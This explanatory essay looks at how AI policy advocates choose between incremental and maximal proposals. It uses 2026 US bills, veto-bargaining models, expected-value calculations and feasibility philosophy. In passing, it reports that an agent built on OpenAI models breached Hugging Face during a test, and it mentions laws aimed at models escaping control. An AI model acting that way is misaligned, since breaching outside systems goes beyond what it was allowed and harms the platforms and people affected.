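# Choosing which AI policies to advocate: likelihood of adoption against impact if adopted

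## The choices open to an AI policy advocate

AI policy advocates try to get governments to adopt, change or reject rules on artificial intelligence. They hold opposing views and include charities that fear a catastrophe, unions, trade associations that want fewer rules, and AI companies with their own draft bills. None has the staff or money to push for everything, so each must decide what to ask for. Two considerations shape that decision. The *likelihood of adoption* is the probability that a proposal becomes binding within a stated time. The *impact if adopted* is how much better or worse things would be with the policy, as officials enforce it in practice, than without it. Proposals that do well on one of these measures often do badly on the other.

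Suppose an organisation with ten staff believes that advanced AI could cause a disaster. It could spend the next year on a state transparency bill modelled on New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*, the law will require AI developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks, report on their models and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Ten people can do a good deal to help a bill like that, such as finding a sponsor, commenting on drafts and lining up witnesses. But a company that met all the bill's requirements could keep training larger models.

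The same ten people could campaign instead for a halt to frontier development, the training of the most capable models. A halt would directly address the danger they fear. It would also end the main business of some very rich companies, and a September 2026 bill containing such a pause faced "long odds" in Congress, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). The transparency bill is an *incremental proposal*, a small change to the *status quo* (the law that stays in force if a proposal fails). The halt is a *maximal proposal*, a demand for the policy the advocate thinks sufficient, and many other proposals fall between the two.

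### Proposals in order of strictness

Strictness is how far a proposal would constrain AI developers compared with present law. The mildest proposals rely on promises, such as the accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight that President Trump and six companies signed in September 2026 (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). The White House announced loosely worded deadlines on 3 December. The companies "will aim to" have an independent board committee review their compliance by the end of January (CNA, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*), but a company that misses this deadline breaks no law.

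Transparency laws are binding, but they rely on companies to describe their own conduct. Illinois's SB 315 requires annual independent audits, and National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* identifies it as the first state law to do so. The law covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its heaviest duties fall on those earning over $500 million a year. The auditors will check whether a developer follows its own safety framework, which is a narrower question than whether its models are safe.

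Emergency powers would let the government intervene against a particular model, but proposals differ so much that supporting such powers in general leaves open which version an advocate wants. The AI Kill Switch Act, from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after a serious incident, with penalties of up to $20 million a day for defying the order, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, has shared a draft bill with Congress that also includes a power to halt a model, but only the Commerce Department could use it, and it would have to persuade a federal judge. The risk would have to be near-term, involve more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, and come from a biological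 weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping control, according to the law firm Baker Botts's *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

Even the tougher version might not cover the incident its sponsors used as an example. Lieu and Moran introduced their bill two days after OpenAI disclosed that an agent built on its models had breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The bill covers only incidents that happen outside structured testing and involve systems a company offers to others. Broadband Breakfast pointed out that the breach began inside a test, with a model OpenAI had not released.

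Licensing would require a developer to get government permission before proceeding, whereas emergency powers let it proceed until the government steps in. The United States has no licensing system for frontier AI. *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, an October opinion piece in Common Dreams, complained about this and called for one. The closest proposal in Congress is a clause in the bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that would require companies to get federal approval before deploying advanced systems.

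A moratorium on data centres restricts buildings and electricity use instead of models, and much of its support comes from people worried about power bills and water. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a federal version in the House in June. It would stop construction until Congress creates a system of government review for AI products, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), so the bill uses the halt as leverage for something close to licensing. In New York, the legislature passed a package in June that included a one-year halt on permits, as French reported in *New York lawmakers pass first-in-nation data center moratorium* (2026), and Governor Kathy Hochul then ordered her own pause on very large data centres.

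A ban on superintelligence and a treaty to extend it abroad are among the strictest options. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Sanders and Casar) defines superintelligence as AI that can match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Individuals who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years. The bill would also commit the United States to seek international agreements against building such systems anywhere. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports a bill with the same aim in Britain.

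| Type of proposal | Example | Status in December 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary accord | White House accord with six companies | Not binding; first deadlines on 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027 | CNA |
| Transparency and incident reporting | New York's RAISE Act | Law; takes effect on 1 January 2027 | The Paypers |
| Mandatory audits | Illinois SB 315 | Law since July 2026; audit duty starts on 1 January 2028 | National Law Review |
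| Emergency powers over a model | AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | In a House committee as of late November | Broadband Breakfast |
| Licensing | Approval before deployment, in the Sanders–Casar bill | Not law; long odds at its launch in September | Los Angeles Times |
| Moratorium on data centres | New York's pause on very large data centres | In force by the governor's order; a stricter bill is on its way to her desk | Dalban (2026), in *New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far* |
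| Ban on superintelligence | The prohibition in the Sanders–Casar bill | Not law; long odds at its launch in September | Los Angeles Times |
| International treaty | The agreements that the Sanders–Casar bill would have the US pursue | No treaty; the duty to seek one is not law either | Sanders and Casar |

The order of the rows is rough, because a shutdown power that no official ever uses may constrain a developer less than a yearly audit, and a company that cannot build data centres in New York can build them in Texas. Three of the rows come from one bill, which combines a licence, a ban and a diplomatic goal. Legislators can split such a bill, so an advocate who backs all of it may end up with only the mildest part. Still, adoption becomes rarer further down the table, except for the data-centre pause.

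### How a proposal becomes binding

A member of the House or Senate introduces a federal bill, and it goes to a committee, where most bills stall. If the committee approves it, the majority's leaders decide whether the full chamber votes. In the Senate, most bills also need 60 of the 100 senators to vote to end debate. Both chambers must pass the same text, and the president must sign it or two-thirds of each chamber must vote to override his veto. Bills can also run out of time, because any bill that has not passed when a two-year Congress ends in January must start again. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) noted that in mid-September the House had a single week left before it broke until after the midterm elections.

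Even a landslide can leave a party short of those thresholds. In *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) counted Democratic majorities of 56–44 in the Senate and at least 259–173 in the House for the Congress that begins in January 2027. On a party-line vote, Democrats would still be four votes short of ending debate in the Senate. In the House, they would be about thirty short of overriding a veto by a president who has resisted calls for more oversight of AI.

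A state bill follows much the same route, ending with a governor, and can fail at as many points. Utah's HB 286, a transparency bill from the Republican Doug Fiefia, cleared a House committee without dissent. The White House then wrote to the state Senate's majority leader calling it "unfixable", and the bill died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). In Illinois, talks over a 638-page bill on data centres broke down this autumn. A senator then filed a 48-page substitute, but too late for both chambers to pass it that week, according to CBS News' *Data center inaction*.

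A state law that survives all this can still fall to *preemption*, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same matter. Under *floor preemption*, the federal law sets a minimum and stricter state laws survive. Whether a president can override state law without Congress is in dispute. Trump's executive order of December 2025 set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argues that the president has no authority to "eliminate" those laws, as reported in Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Executive orders are quick to issue, but a successor can revoke them just as quickly. A successor could also revoke New York's data-centre pause, which is one reason to want the statute.

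In the European Union, the Commission proposes a regulation, and the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the national governments, must both approve it. The regulation then applies directly in every member country without separate national laws, as the EU's AI Act does. A treaty binds only the states that ratify it. In the United States, ratification requires the consent of two-thirds of the senators present, and no world legislature can force a reluctant government to join or stop it from leaving. A treaty has the widest reach of any option in the table, which matters to an advocate who thinks danger will come from whichever country keeps developing AI, but it can also fail at the most points.

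### Who advocates, and against whom

Safety groups and think tanks write proposals and brief officials, and they sometimes criticize bills on their own subject. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that when two House members published a bipartisan draft in June, one safety group objected that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Pause campaigners want frontier development to stop until someone can show that it is safe. They have some allies inside the companies. A safety researcher at OpenAI and an engineer at Google DeepMind, speaking for himself, endorsed the Sanders–Casar bill.

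Other advocates have different priorities, such as unions that want to protect jobs and working conditions, and child-safety groups that want limits on chatbots. State protections for minors are unusually secure, since even the House bill that would override state rules on frontier developers leaves them in place. Allies like these bring votes, but they can also change how a bill is perceived. *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy* (Leicht, 2024) argues that the actors' union SAG-AFTRA made it easier for critics to dismiss the whole coalition behind SB 1047, a California safety bill that failed in 2024, as self-interested when it supported the bill. In the Illinois talks, environmental groups blamed organised labour as well as the industry for the proposals they disliked.

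AI companies advocate for themselves, sometimes supporting rules and sometimes opposing them. Anthropic's draft would do both by creating federal duties and overriding some state ones. Trade associations represent many companies at once. Political action committees raise money to help elect or defeat candidates, so they try to influence which legislators vote on a bill rather than its text.

Opponents of regulation also have to choose between modest and sweeping demands. In 2025 they sought a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. Its backers cut it to five years in search of a compromise, but the Senate still removed it by 99 votes to 1, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The June 2026 House draft included a three-year moratorium covering only laws that specifically regulate how companies develop models. By late November the Democratic co-author of its successor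 was rewriting that bill to let stricter state laws stand. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, which represents technology companies, had asked Connecticut's governor to veto a broad AI law without success, as reported in Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The association can hold out for a single national rulebook, or accept a federal minimum that leaves its members with some of the differences between state laws that they object to. It estimates that preemption, if adopted, would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, but this figure rests on its own assumptions.

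### Predicting a policy, wanting it and working for it

People often confuse three claims about a policy: that it will pass, that it should pass, and that a given organisation should spend its time on it. An engineer, for example, can want a ban he expects to fail. The third claim also depends on the *advocate's contribution*, which is how much the advocate's own work changes the likelihood of adoption. The RAISE Act will take effect on 1 January whatever a ten-person organisation does in December, so more lobbying for its passage would add nothing, however good the law may be. A bill that is unlikely to pass can be a better use of the same month if a little work would improve its chances.

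Predictions also go out of date. In July 2026 Micaela Lara Cadena, a state representative in New Mexico, and three colleagues proposed a moratorium on new large data centres, and other legislators told them the idea was "dead on arrival". By September Deb Haaland had added a moratorium to her platform for governor. She won, and has promised to order a pause on her first day in office, according to KRWG's *New Mexico lawmakers draft data center ground rules for 2027 session* (2026). The July forecast may have been reasonable given what people knew then, but anyone who dropped the idea because of it would have missed the election season that changed its prospects. Lara Cadena now worries that late converts will weaken the rules that follow the pause.

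An advocate can treat political interest as something to change, as a fixed limit, or as something that will rise again later. Whittlestone, in *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren’t interested*, recommends a kind of work for each: making the case for safety policy to officials and the public; designing proposals that reduce risk and also serve aims governments already have, such as preparing for crises; and drafting rules now so that they are ready when an incident makes them possible. She would like all three to happen at once, but thinks any single organisation is unlikely to manage that and suggests that groups divide the work. An organisation of ten people probably has to choose among them.

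An advocate's choice depends partly on how many chances to change policy they expect. In 2024, Leicht looked back on the burst of interest that followed ChatGPT. He thought safety advocates had pushed for binding rules too early and had roused an opposition that would be better prepared next time. He would have put more of the effort into government institutions that build expertise, such as the AI safety institutes. But he acknowledged that anyone who believed this was the only chance should, if anything, have gone further.

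## Combining likelihood and impact: the expected-value calculation

The simplest way to combine the likelihood of adoption with the impact if adopted is to multiply them. Suppose an advocate thinks a transparency bill has a 62% chance of passing and an impact score of 10, while a halt to frontier development has a 2% chance and a score of 100. The bill then has an *expected value*, or average result over many runs of the same gamble, of 6.2, and the halt has one of 2.0. By this rule, the advocate should work on the transparency bill.

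Impact scores have no natural unit. Scoring the halt at 100 and the bill at 10 means only that the advocate thinks the halt would do ten times as much good, and nobody can look that ratio up. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that scores AI proposals by how much they emphasise each of five aims, such as national security or civil and human rights. But the tool does not assess whether a policy would work or is desirable, so the advocate still has to judge its impact.

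### Quality times power

Jason Green-Lowe, an advocate at the Center for AI Policy, which lobbied Congress for safety laws, suggests a similar formula in his essay series *An Activist View of AI Governance*. He puts the expected value of the AI safety movement's policy work at roughly Q × P, where Q is the quality of its ideas and P is the power of its advocacy. If P is close to zero, even excellent ideas achieve almost nothing. He bases his case partly on how little time congressional staff have. A staffer who works 3,000 hours a year and covers six policy areas, each with about 20 topics and 25 proposals per topic, has one hour a year for each proposal. Green-Lowe thinks interruptions cut this to about 20 or 30 minutes. A proposal that nobody brings to the staffer's attention may get no time at all.

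Green-Lowe estimated that US AI governance had three researchers for every advocate, and he called this ratio backwards. If quality and power each rose in proportion to staff, his formula would support moving people into advocacy only until the split was even. A movement with three-quarters of its people in research would score 0.75 × 0.25, or about 0.19, while an even split would score 0.25, and having more advocates than researchers would lower the score again. His case for an advocate majority therefore rests on a separate claim, that the main obstacle is the companies' incentives and that more knowledge will not change them.

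Q × P is less useful for choosing between policies, because P describes only the movement, and a policy's chances also depend on what the bill would do. The same lobbyists will get further with a transparency bill than with a halt, because the companies have more reason to fight a halt.

### What the advocate adds

Both formulas also give the advocate credit for things that would have happened anyway. The correction is to count only the advocate's contribution:

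*value of the work = (likelihood with the work − likelihood without it) × impact if adopted*

This can reverse the ranking. Suppose a month's work would raise either the transparency bill's chances from 60% to 62% or the halt's from 1% to 2%.

| | Transparency bill | Halt |
|---|---|---|
| Impact if adopted | 10 | 100 |
| Likelihood without the work | 60% | 1% |
| Likelihood with the work | 62% | 2% |
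| Likelihood × impact | 6.2 | 2.0 |
| Advocate's contribution × impact | 0.2 | 1.0 |

A month of advocacy adds only 0.2 points to the transparency bill's expected value, because 6.0 of its 6.2 points would be there without the advocate's work. A month spent on the halt adds five times as much, even though the halt will almost certainly fail.

The corrected formula does not always favour long shots. If the same month of work raised the halt's chance of adoption only from 1% to 1.1%, it would be worth 0.1, and the transparency bill would be the better choice. Cost also matters, and if the halt campaign needed five times the staff to gain the original one percentage point, the two would be equally good uses of money. The estimated chance of adoption without the work has to account for whatever other groups would do, so an organisation that finds a witness for a hearing contributes nothing if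 an ally would have found one just as good.

### How strict a proposal to draft

The transparency bill and the halt were each given a fixed impact and chance of adoption, but an advocate who helps write a bill can make it stricter or milder, which changes both. *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) supplied the standard model of this choice. In the model, a school superintendent who wants to spend as much as possible proposes a budget, and voters can only accept or reject it. If they reject it, spending falls back to a level fixed in law, which may be zero. Voters who would have liked a modest budget will then approve a large one, because a school with no money is worse. The lower the fallback, the larger the budget the superintendent can get. In Oregon, where a district's fallback depended on its spending in 1916, the model implies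 that districts with a low fallback should end up with larger budgets, other things being equal.

The same reasoning works for a bill and a legislator. Cameron and McCarty (2004), in *Models of Vetoes and Veto Bargaining*, place policies on a line and assume that each decision-maker prefers the policy closest to their ideal. Suppose the status quo, with no AI law, is at 0 and higher numbers mean stricter laws. If a legislator's ideal law is at 3, the status quo and a law at 6 are equally far from her ideal, so she will accept any law up to 6 if the alternative is no law. In general, a legislator with ideal point *m* accepts any proposal up to 2*m*.

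In the 1978 model the proposer knows what the voters want, so a sensible proposal never fails. Romer and Rosenthal themselves added one kind of uncertainty in *Bureaucrats Versus Voters* (1979), about which voters would turn out. For an AI bill, the bigger unknown is the ideal point of the legislator whose vote decides the matter. Suppose it is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 5. A proposal of strictness *s* passes if her ideal point is at least *s*/2, and the probability of that is

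*P(s) = 1 − s/10*

A law with a strictness of 2 has an 80% chance of passing, a law at 5 has a 50% chance, and a law at 10 has no chance. The best strictness then depends on how impact rises with strictness. Advocates disagree about this because they disagree about where the danger from AI lies.

| How impact rises with strictness | Best strictness | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|
| Early steps matter most (impact = √*s*) | 3.3 | 67% |
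| Every step matters equally (impact = *s*) | 5 | 50% |
| Later steps matter most (impact = *s*²) | 6.7 | 33% |
| Laws below 8 are worthless, and those at 8 or above are equally good | 8 | 20% |

In the second row, for example, the expected value is *s* × (1 − *s*/10). It is 2.4 at a strictness of 4, 2.5 at 5 and 2.4 at 6, so it peaks at 5. If impact rises as *s* to the power *k*, the best strictness is 10*k*/(*k* + 1), which gives the first three rows.

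Someone who thinks basic reporting duties bring most of the benefit is close to the first row, while a pause campaigner who thinks anything short of a halt leaves the danger in place is in the last. Even if they agreed completely about what Congress is likely to pass, they could both be right, given their beliefs about the benefits, to ask for laws at 3.3 and 8 respectively.

The first three rows follow one rule. An advocate should keep making a proposal stricter as long as the percentage gain in impact is larger than the percentage loss in likelihood, and stop where the two are equal. In symbols, with *V(s)* for impact:

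*V′(s)/V(s) = −P′(s)/P(s)*

When each step adds the same impact, going from 3 to 3.1 raises the impact by 3.3% and cuts the chance of passing from 70% to 69%, a loss of 1.4%, so it is worth going further. Going from 5 to 5.1 gains 2% and loses 2%. Going from 8 to 8.1 gains 1.25% and loses 5%, because the chance falls from 20% to 19%. Measuring the loss in percentage points can be misleading, because losing one point is a small loss for a bill with a 70% chance but halves the expected value of a bill with a 2% chance. The rule doesn't work in the last row, where impact jumps from nothing to its full value at 8. There the advocate should ask for the mildest law that achieves that impact.

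Cameron and McCarty work through a version with only two possible bills. The status quo is at 0, and Congress wants a law at 1. The president's ideal point is either 0.25 or 0.6, and Congress does not know which. Either president would sign a bill at 0.5, but only the one at 0.6 would sign a bill at 1. The bill at 1 is worth twice as much to Congress, so Congress should send it if the president is at least 50% likely to sign it.

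### Mistakes, concessions and menus

Small mistakes in choosing how strict a policy to ask for matter little when impact rises smoothly with strictness. If each step adds the same impact, an advocate who asks for 4 or 6 instead of 5 loses only 4% of the expected value. But if the policy has no impact below a threshold of 8, asking for 9 instead of 8 halves the expected value, and asking for 7.9 reduces it to zero. An advocate who believes there is a threshold but is unsure exactly where it is should therefore err on the side of asking for too much.

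Many advocates will be unsure whether there is a threshold. Suppose an advocate thinks either that every step matters equally, or that nothing below 8 helps and any law from 8 upwards is worth 10. Asking for 5 has an expected value of 2.5 in the first case and zero in the second, while asking for 8 has an expected value of 1.6 and 2.0 respectively. The advocate should ask for 8 if they put the chance of a threshold above about 31%. If a law that reached the threshold were worth only 5, they would need to put that chance above about 47%. So an advocate who thinks modest laws probably help can still have good reason to ask for a strict one.

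A proposer often gains by making a small concession. Kartik, Kleiner and Van Weelden (2020), in *Delegation in Veto Bargaining*, study a proposer who does not know what the other side will accept. If the proposer's satisfaction levels off near their ideal policy, a small concession barely reduces it but raises the chance of avoiding a veto by a definite amount, so offering only the ideal is never best. Refusing all compromise can be best if every step away from the ideal hurts the proposer equally and the other side is more likely to be near the proposer's end of the range than near the status quo.

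Kartik and colleagues also show why a proposer may do better by offering a range of options. A bill that authorises spending up to a ceiling does this, since an executive who controls the agency can choose any amount below it. In the AI example, a legislator offered the full range would choose her own ideal point. If early steps matter most, offering the range raises the expected value from 1.22 under the best single proposal to 1.49, because some law passes unless the legislator wants none. If every step matters equally, the range and the best single proposal tie at 2.5. If nothing below 8 helps, the range achieves nothing, because no legislator's ideal point is above 5. An advocate who believes in that threshold therefore has a reason not to offer milder options. Turning down a compromise already on offer is a harder decision, since it also depends on whether a better one will come.

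### Where the model fits and where it does not

The trade-off between strictness and likelihood holds whether one legislator or a group decides. *Strategic Voting over Strategic Proposals* (2014) models a group voting on an offer from a proposer whose interests oppose theirs. In this model, an offer the voters like better is more likely to pass under any voting rule.

The model depends on a take-it-or-leave-it choice, but in a committee, another member can propose a milder amendment. Romer and Rosenthal contrast their model with open competition between proposals, in which the result tends towards what the median voter wants. The strictness of an advocate's first draft would then matter much less. The model fits better once nobody can change the text, as when a governor is deciding whether to sign a bill or voters are deciding on a ballot initiative.

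It also assumes that everyone knows what a law would do. Callander and McCarty's *Agenda Control under Policy Uncertainty* (2023) drops this assumption. A new policy may overshoot, fall short or move things in the wrong direction, and this risk makes legislators reject some changes even when they would prefer the intended outcome to the status quo. As a crude addition to the AI example, suppose the legislator dislikes the risk from each step of strictness as much as she dislikes a law being a quarter of a step further from her ideal. She would then accept laws up to 1.6*m* instead of 2*m*. A law at 2 would pass 75% of the time instead of 80%, but a law at 8 would drop from 20% to zero. On these numbers, strict proposals gain the most from research that shows legislators what a rule would do. Green-Lowe's formula counts such research only towards the quality of ideas, but here it also raises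 the chance of adoption.

Legislators may also be unsure how bad doing nothing would be. *Two-sided uncertainty in the monopoly agenda setter model* (Banks, 1993) analyses a proposer who knows what will happen if the proposal fails, and voters who do not. In the paper's equilibrium, the proposer asks for less than if the voters knew, and the proposal is more likely to pass. An AI company with alarming test results that Congress has not seen would be in roughly the proposer's position.

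### Writing the text and changing minds

The table of best strictness assumes that nothing would pass without the advocate's proposal. If so, the whole likelihood of adoption is due to the advocate, and multiplying it by impact gives the right answer. That assumption may be nearly true for a sponsor who decides what goes into the only bill on a subject. Most AI advocates have less control over the text and spend more of their time trying to change what legislators want.

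Suppose a campaign moves the deciding legislator's ideal point up by 0.1, wherever it was before. This raises the chance of passing by two percentage points for almost every possible law. A law at 2 goes from 80% to 82%, and a law at 9 goes from 10% to 12%. Because the increase is the same, the campaign does the most good if the bill up for a vote is the strict one. A sponsor and a campaign group with identical views about AI might therefore do best by asking for different things.

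That result comes from assuming that the legislator's ideal point is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 5. If it is more likely to be near 2.5, a small change of mind is much more likely to decide the vote on a law at 5 than on a law at 9. An advocate choosing where to campaign should look for the strictest proposal that still has many legislators close to the line between yes and no. The example also assumes that demanding a very strict law moves legislators towards regulation, but this could put some of them off.

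### Counting every outcome

A campaign can change the chances of laws other than the one it is about. The full calculation lists everything that might happen, multiplies the change in each outcome's probability by its value, and adds up the results:

*value of the work = sum over all outcomes of (change in probability × value)*

The changes in the probabilities of the possible outcomes must add up to zero, because one outcome can become more likely only if another becomes less likely. For example, the campaign for a halt might frighten some legislators away from the transparency bill and also help the industry win preemption with no federal duties in return.

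| Outcome | Value | Without the campaign | With the campaign | Effect on the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halt | 100 | 1% | 2% | +1.0 |
| Transparency law | 10 | 60% | 58% | −0.2 |
| Preemption without federal duties | −20 | 15% | 17% | −0.4 |
| No change | 0 | 24% | 23% | 0 |
| Total | | 100% | 100% | +0.4 |

The campaign is now worth 0.4 instead of 1.0, which is still twice the 0.2 from a month on the transparency bill. If the chance of preemption rose to 20% instead of 17%, with "no change" falling to 20%, the total would be −0.2, and the advocate would do better not to campaign. The side effects could also be good, since a campaign for a halt might make a transparency law look moderate and raise its chances. An advocate who counts only the +1.0 assumes that all such effects are zero.

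The calculation should also include a law's effect on later laws. Suppose that passing the transparency law would raise the chance of a later halt by five percentage points. That adds 5 to the law's value of 10, so a month that makes the law two points more likely is worth 0.3 instead of 0.2. If the law instead lowered the chance of a halt by five points, the month would be worth 0.1, and if it lowered the chance by ten points, the month would be worth nothing.

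The agenda-setter model gives one reason why a first law might make a second harder to pass. When there is no law (a policy of 0), a legislator with an ideal point of 3 accepts anything up to 6. Once a law at 2 is in force, she accepts nothing above 4, because the new status quo is only one step from her ideal. The model holds her ideal point fixed, but experience with the first law might change it.

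Opponents of regulation can use the same calculation with their own values. A trade association might give preemption a positive score and the halt a very negative one. It could then be better off accepting a transparency law it dislikes if that made a halt slightly less likely.

### Very small probabilities and very large stakes

The halt leads in these examples because advocacy is assumed to raise its chance of adoption from 1% to 2%, a difference nobody can observe. If the true increase were from 0.1% to 0.2%, the work's expected value would be 0.1, before any side effects, and the transparency bill would rank higher. An error of one percentage point hardly matters for a bill at 60%, but it can double a long shot's expected value or reduce it to zero. An advocate who picks the long shot with the highest estimate out of thirty will also tend to pick one whose estimate is too high.

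Much of this objection also applies to likely bills. An advocate can see whether the transparency bill passes, but not whether a month's work raised its chances by two percentage points or not at all. Advocates have to guess their contribution in both cases, and they can't compare the two options without guessing.

Leaving side effects aside, the halt campaign matches the transparency campaign if the advocate's work adds 0.2 percentage points, or one chance in 500, to the chance of adoption. Judging whether a month's work could do that is easier than estimating its exact contribution. Uncertainty about the contribution doesn't justify entering zero. If it is equally likely to be nothing, 0.1 points or a full point, the average is about 0.37 points, which is enough to put the halt campaign ahead. Nearly all of that average comes from the most hopeful case, though, so the advocate needs some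 evidence for it, such as a committee chair who is willing to hold a hearing. The selection effect is a reason to lower the estimate towards the record of similar bills.

Enormous stakes create a different problem. An advocate who thinks a treaty would prevent human extinction might score it at a million. One chance in 100,000 of bringing it about is then worth 10, fifty times the 0.2 from the transparency bill. A high enough score can produce the same result for any probability above zero, however small. Philosophers use *fanaticism* to mean the willingness to give up a near-certain benefit for a tiny chance of a vast one.

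The comparison is unfair because it counts the value of preventing extinction for only one of the two policies. If preventing extinction is worth a million, a transparency law that removed a thousandth of the risk would be worth 1,000. Making that law two percentage points more likely to pass would be worth 20, which would put it ahead again. When both policies are valued this way, the million cancels out, and the ranking depends on how much of the risk each policy removes and how much advocacy changes its chances of adoption. A treaty can still rank higher, but only if the advocate thinks the transparency law would do almost nothing to prevent extinction.

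Large stakes also magnify the harm a campaign could do. If the campaign has a 1 in 100,000 chance of bringing about the treaty, and the same chance of ruining a treaty that governments would otherwise have signed, the expected benefit and harm cancel. When the chances are this small, an advocate will rarely have evidence about which is greater, and without that evidence the calculation gives no guidance.

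One way to stop tiny chances from dominating the calculation is to ignore all probabilities below some cut-off, such as one in 10,000. But the answer then depends on how people divide up the work. If a thousand groups each add one chance in 100,000, together they add a percentage point, yet under this rule none of them would act. Similarly, a single voter almost never decides an election, but someone who cares about everyone the result affects can still have good reason to vote.

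A chance of 1% or 2% is nowhere near that cut-off, and people routinely insure their homes against smaller yearly risks. In practice, though, an organisation backing a proposal with a 2% chance will probably have nothing to show for it. A large movement can spread that risk. If it ran a hundred independent campaigns, each with a 1% chance, the chance of at least one success would be about 63%. But campaigns aimed at the same Congress and president would tend to fail together. Spreading campaigns across several states and countries would reduce that problem.

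## What likelihood of adoption means and how well it can be judged

The 62% for the transparency bill and the 2% for the halt were invented. An advocate for a real proposal often starts from someone else's judgment, such as a funder or a congressional aide calling it "infeasible". That word can mean at least four things, and each calls for a different response.

| Meaning of "infeasible" | Example | What could change it |
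|---|---|---|
| Impossible | A treaty whose inspectors must detect every training run on Earth, if no technique can do that | New technology |
| Improbable | An AI company deleting its best model tomorrow, which it could easily do | A reason to want to |
| Improbable even if people try | One small country persuading every AI power to sign a treaty this year | More allies or more time |
| Unpopular with those now in power | A state AI law that the White House opposes | An election or a change of mind |

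In *Political Feasibility* (2012), Gilabert and Lawford-Smith start from the rough idea that something is feasible if people could actually bring it about. Silva (2019) credits the article with helping to start the current debate among philosophers. Bare possibility is too weak a test because, as Lawford-Smith (2011) had pointed out, it makes almost every proposal feasible, including those of anarchists and communists. Probability is too strict a test because people can do things they almost certainly won't do. Southwood, in *The feasibility issue*, borrows the philosopher David Estlund's example of someone who is virtually certain not to do a chicken dance in front of their boss, although nothing prevents them from doing one.

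Gilabert and Lawford-Smith therefore use two tests, which Hamlin quotes in full in *Feasibility Four Ways* (2017). The first rules out any outcome that would breach a hard constraint, one that holds always and everywhere. The second ranks outcomes by how likely people would be to bring them about if they tried, given softer constraints that vary with circumstances.

The condition "if they tried" creates another problem, because a person may be unable to try. Southwood imagines that the swimmer Michael Phelps has such a phobia of jellyfish that he cannot try to save someone drowning among harmless ones. Phelps would succeed if he tried, so the rescue is feasible under the second test, and many people find that wrong. By contrast, a senator who fears she would lose the next election if she voted yes can still vote yes. An advocate who mistakes her unwillingness for inability will give up on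 persuading her too soon.

### Where the obstacle lies

The expected-value calculation needs the plain probability, which includes the chance that nobody tries. A halt that Congress could pass but never will has a likelihood of adoption near zero, however feasible a philosopher might find it. Splitting that probability in two still helps an advocate decide what to work on:

*likelihood of adoption = chance of a serious attempt × chance of success given an attempt*

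Suppose two proposals each have a 2% chance of being adopted. The first has a 10% chance of a serious attempt, which would succeed 20% of the time. The second has an 80% chance of an attempt, which would succeed only 2.5% of the time. A campaign that makes an attempt five percentage points more likely adds one point to the first proposal's chance of adoption and an eighth of a point to the second's. The second proposal already has people willing to try, so its advocates should work on the committee votes that would stop it.

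The split only makes sense if the advocate says whose attempt counts. If majorities in both chambers and the president all try to pass a bill, it will almost certainly pass, so nearly any law is feasible for "Congress" as a whole. But a lone sponsor can try for ten years and fail. Southwood thinks the philosophical accounts handle groups badly for this reason. Even if each member of a group could do her part, the members may not be able to work together.

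Hamlin adds two complications. The first is that several actions may each be feasible even though doing all of them is not. Small organisations are usually in this position, and so is a Congress with one week left before a recess. The second is that some things are infeasible only because of what people don't yet know, as space flight was in the early twentieth century. If a disease has no vaccine yet, wanting to eradicate it is a reason to fund the research. By the same reasoning, someone who wants an AI treaty that nobody can yet verify could spend the next few years working on verification methods.

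Opposition from those now in power is the least permanent of the four obstacles. The New Mexico legislators who called a data-centre moratorium "dead on arrival" in July were describing their colleagues' views that month. Southwood warns that ignoring feasibility can end in catastrophe, citing the failed Marxist experiments of the twentieth century. He also warns that wrongly believing something is infeasible leads people to settle for less than they should and to make excuses for the status quo.

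### Recommending what will not be carried through

Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter described a related problem in *Oughts, Options, and Actualism* (1986). An editor invites Professor Procrastinate to review a book. He is the best person for the job, and the best outcome would be for him to accept and write the review, which he can do. But if he accepts, he will keep putting it off and never write it. If he declines, the editor will find a less expert reviewer who delivers on time.

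Jackson and Pargetter concluded that he ought to decline, because what he ought to do depends on what he would actually do next. Philosophers call this view *actualism*. *Possibilists* reply that he ought to accept, since accepting is part of the best course open to him and his laziness is no excuse. Jackson and Pargetter agreed that he ought to accept and write, taken as one course of action, but still held that he ought not to take the first step of accepting.

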